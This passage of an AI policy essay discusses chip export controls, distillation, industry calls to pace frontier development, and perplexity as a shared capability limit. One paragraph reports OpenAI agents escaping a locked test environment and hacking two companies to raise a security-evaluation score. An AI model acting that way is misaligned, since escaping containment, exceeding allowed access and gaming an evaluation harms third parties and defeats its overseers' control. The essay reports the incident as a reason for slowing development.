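These forecasts were made a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's is based on a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Z.ai was already adapting, and on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The Washington Sun reported that, as of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

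Chip controls are the strongest of the four measures against new Chinese frontier models. They hinder both re-creation and distillation, since training a student model also takes compute. They have no effect on weights already downloaded. They slow a Chinese developer that tests carefully as much as one that doesn't test at all, and they don't restrict a careless developer in a country that can buy the chips. Truth on the Market argues that export controls should be abandoned altogether because they miss their aims and impose serious costs.

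Amodei defends chip controls mainly as a way to stop China from building the strongest models, with less misuse as a side benefit. The controls restrict careful and careless developers alike, but that matters less if their main purpose is to limit China.

### Slowing the leaders

These measures are all meant to hold followers back, but some people inside the leading companies also wanted a way to slow themselves down. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

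A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 had signed it within a day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

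The open letter asks for the means to slow AI development, but does not yet ask anyone to use them. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed it, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". He argues that without groundwork now, coordination will either fail later or need much worse methods.

The "prisoner's dilemma" in Axios' headline is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. The signatories went to a government because a company that slows alone loses customers and staff and, as in Gan's model, reduces the risk far less than if all the companies slowed together.

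In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow their models' improvement now so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that progress would still seem fast after the slowdown he proposes.

OpenAI offered a more specific plan on 30 November. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

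An agreement of this kind needs a measurement that every company accepts. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On average, a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better. It takes little compute to calculate and tends to fall smoothly as developers scale up training.

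Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning shows why Kaplan's last point matters, because it rewarded right answers rather than better prediction of ordinary text. A developer could stay under a perplexity limit and still make its model much better at mathematics or hacking. Distillation poses a similar problem, because a small student model can learn a narrow skill from its teacher without becoming good at predicting text in general. Perplexity might work as one of several measures, but it would be a poor way to limit dangerous capabilities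 on its own.

### What followers do meanwhile

If the leaders slow down and a follower doesn't, the follower eventually catches up. A follower that is four months behind and keeps moving at the leaders' old pace would catch up in eight months if the leaders halved their speed, or in 16 months if they slowed by a quarter.

Critics of a slowdown fear that it would let followers catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who had written a series of posts about winning that week. The fear is reasonable, but it assumes that followers can keep up their speed without a leader to follow. They have relied on leaders to show which methods work and to supply answers for distillation. If leaders slowed down, followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

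One answer is to hold the followers back at the same time, with chip controls and defences against distillation. These would let the leaders slow down without losing their position, and Amodei has supported both for years. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead has to be in, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If China responded by racing harder, the policy would make an agreement harder to reach.

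Another answer is to include the followers. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten it too. The US and Chinese governments had a chance to talk when President Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September. But the US had accused six Chinese companies of distillation two weeks earlier, and in November it restricted their use of rented chips. Each measure may be justified, but together they make it harder to persuade Beijing that a proposal for joint limits isn't another attempt to hold China back.

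A slowdown can also shorten the time defenders have to prepare, which both camps tend to overlook. If Anthropic had reached Mythos Preview's level in July instead of April and Moonshot had still published in November, defenders would have had four months instead of seven. Slowing the leaders makes their own models less dangerous for a while and gives everyone longer to prepare for capabilities that nobody else is close to, but it leaves defenders less time to prepare for a capability that a follower will reach on the same date anyway.
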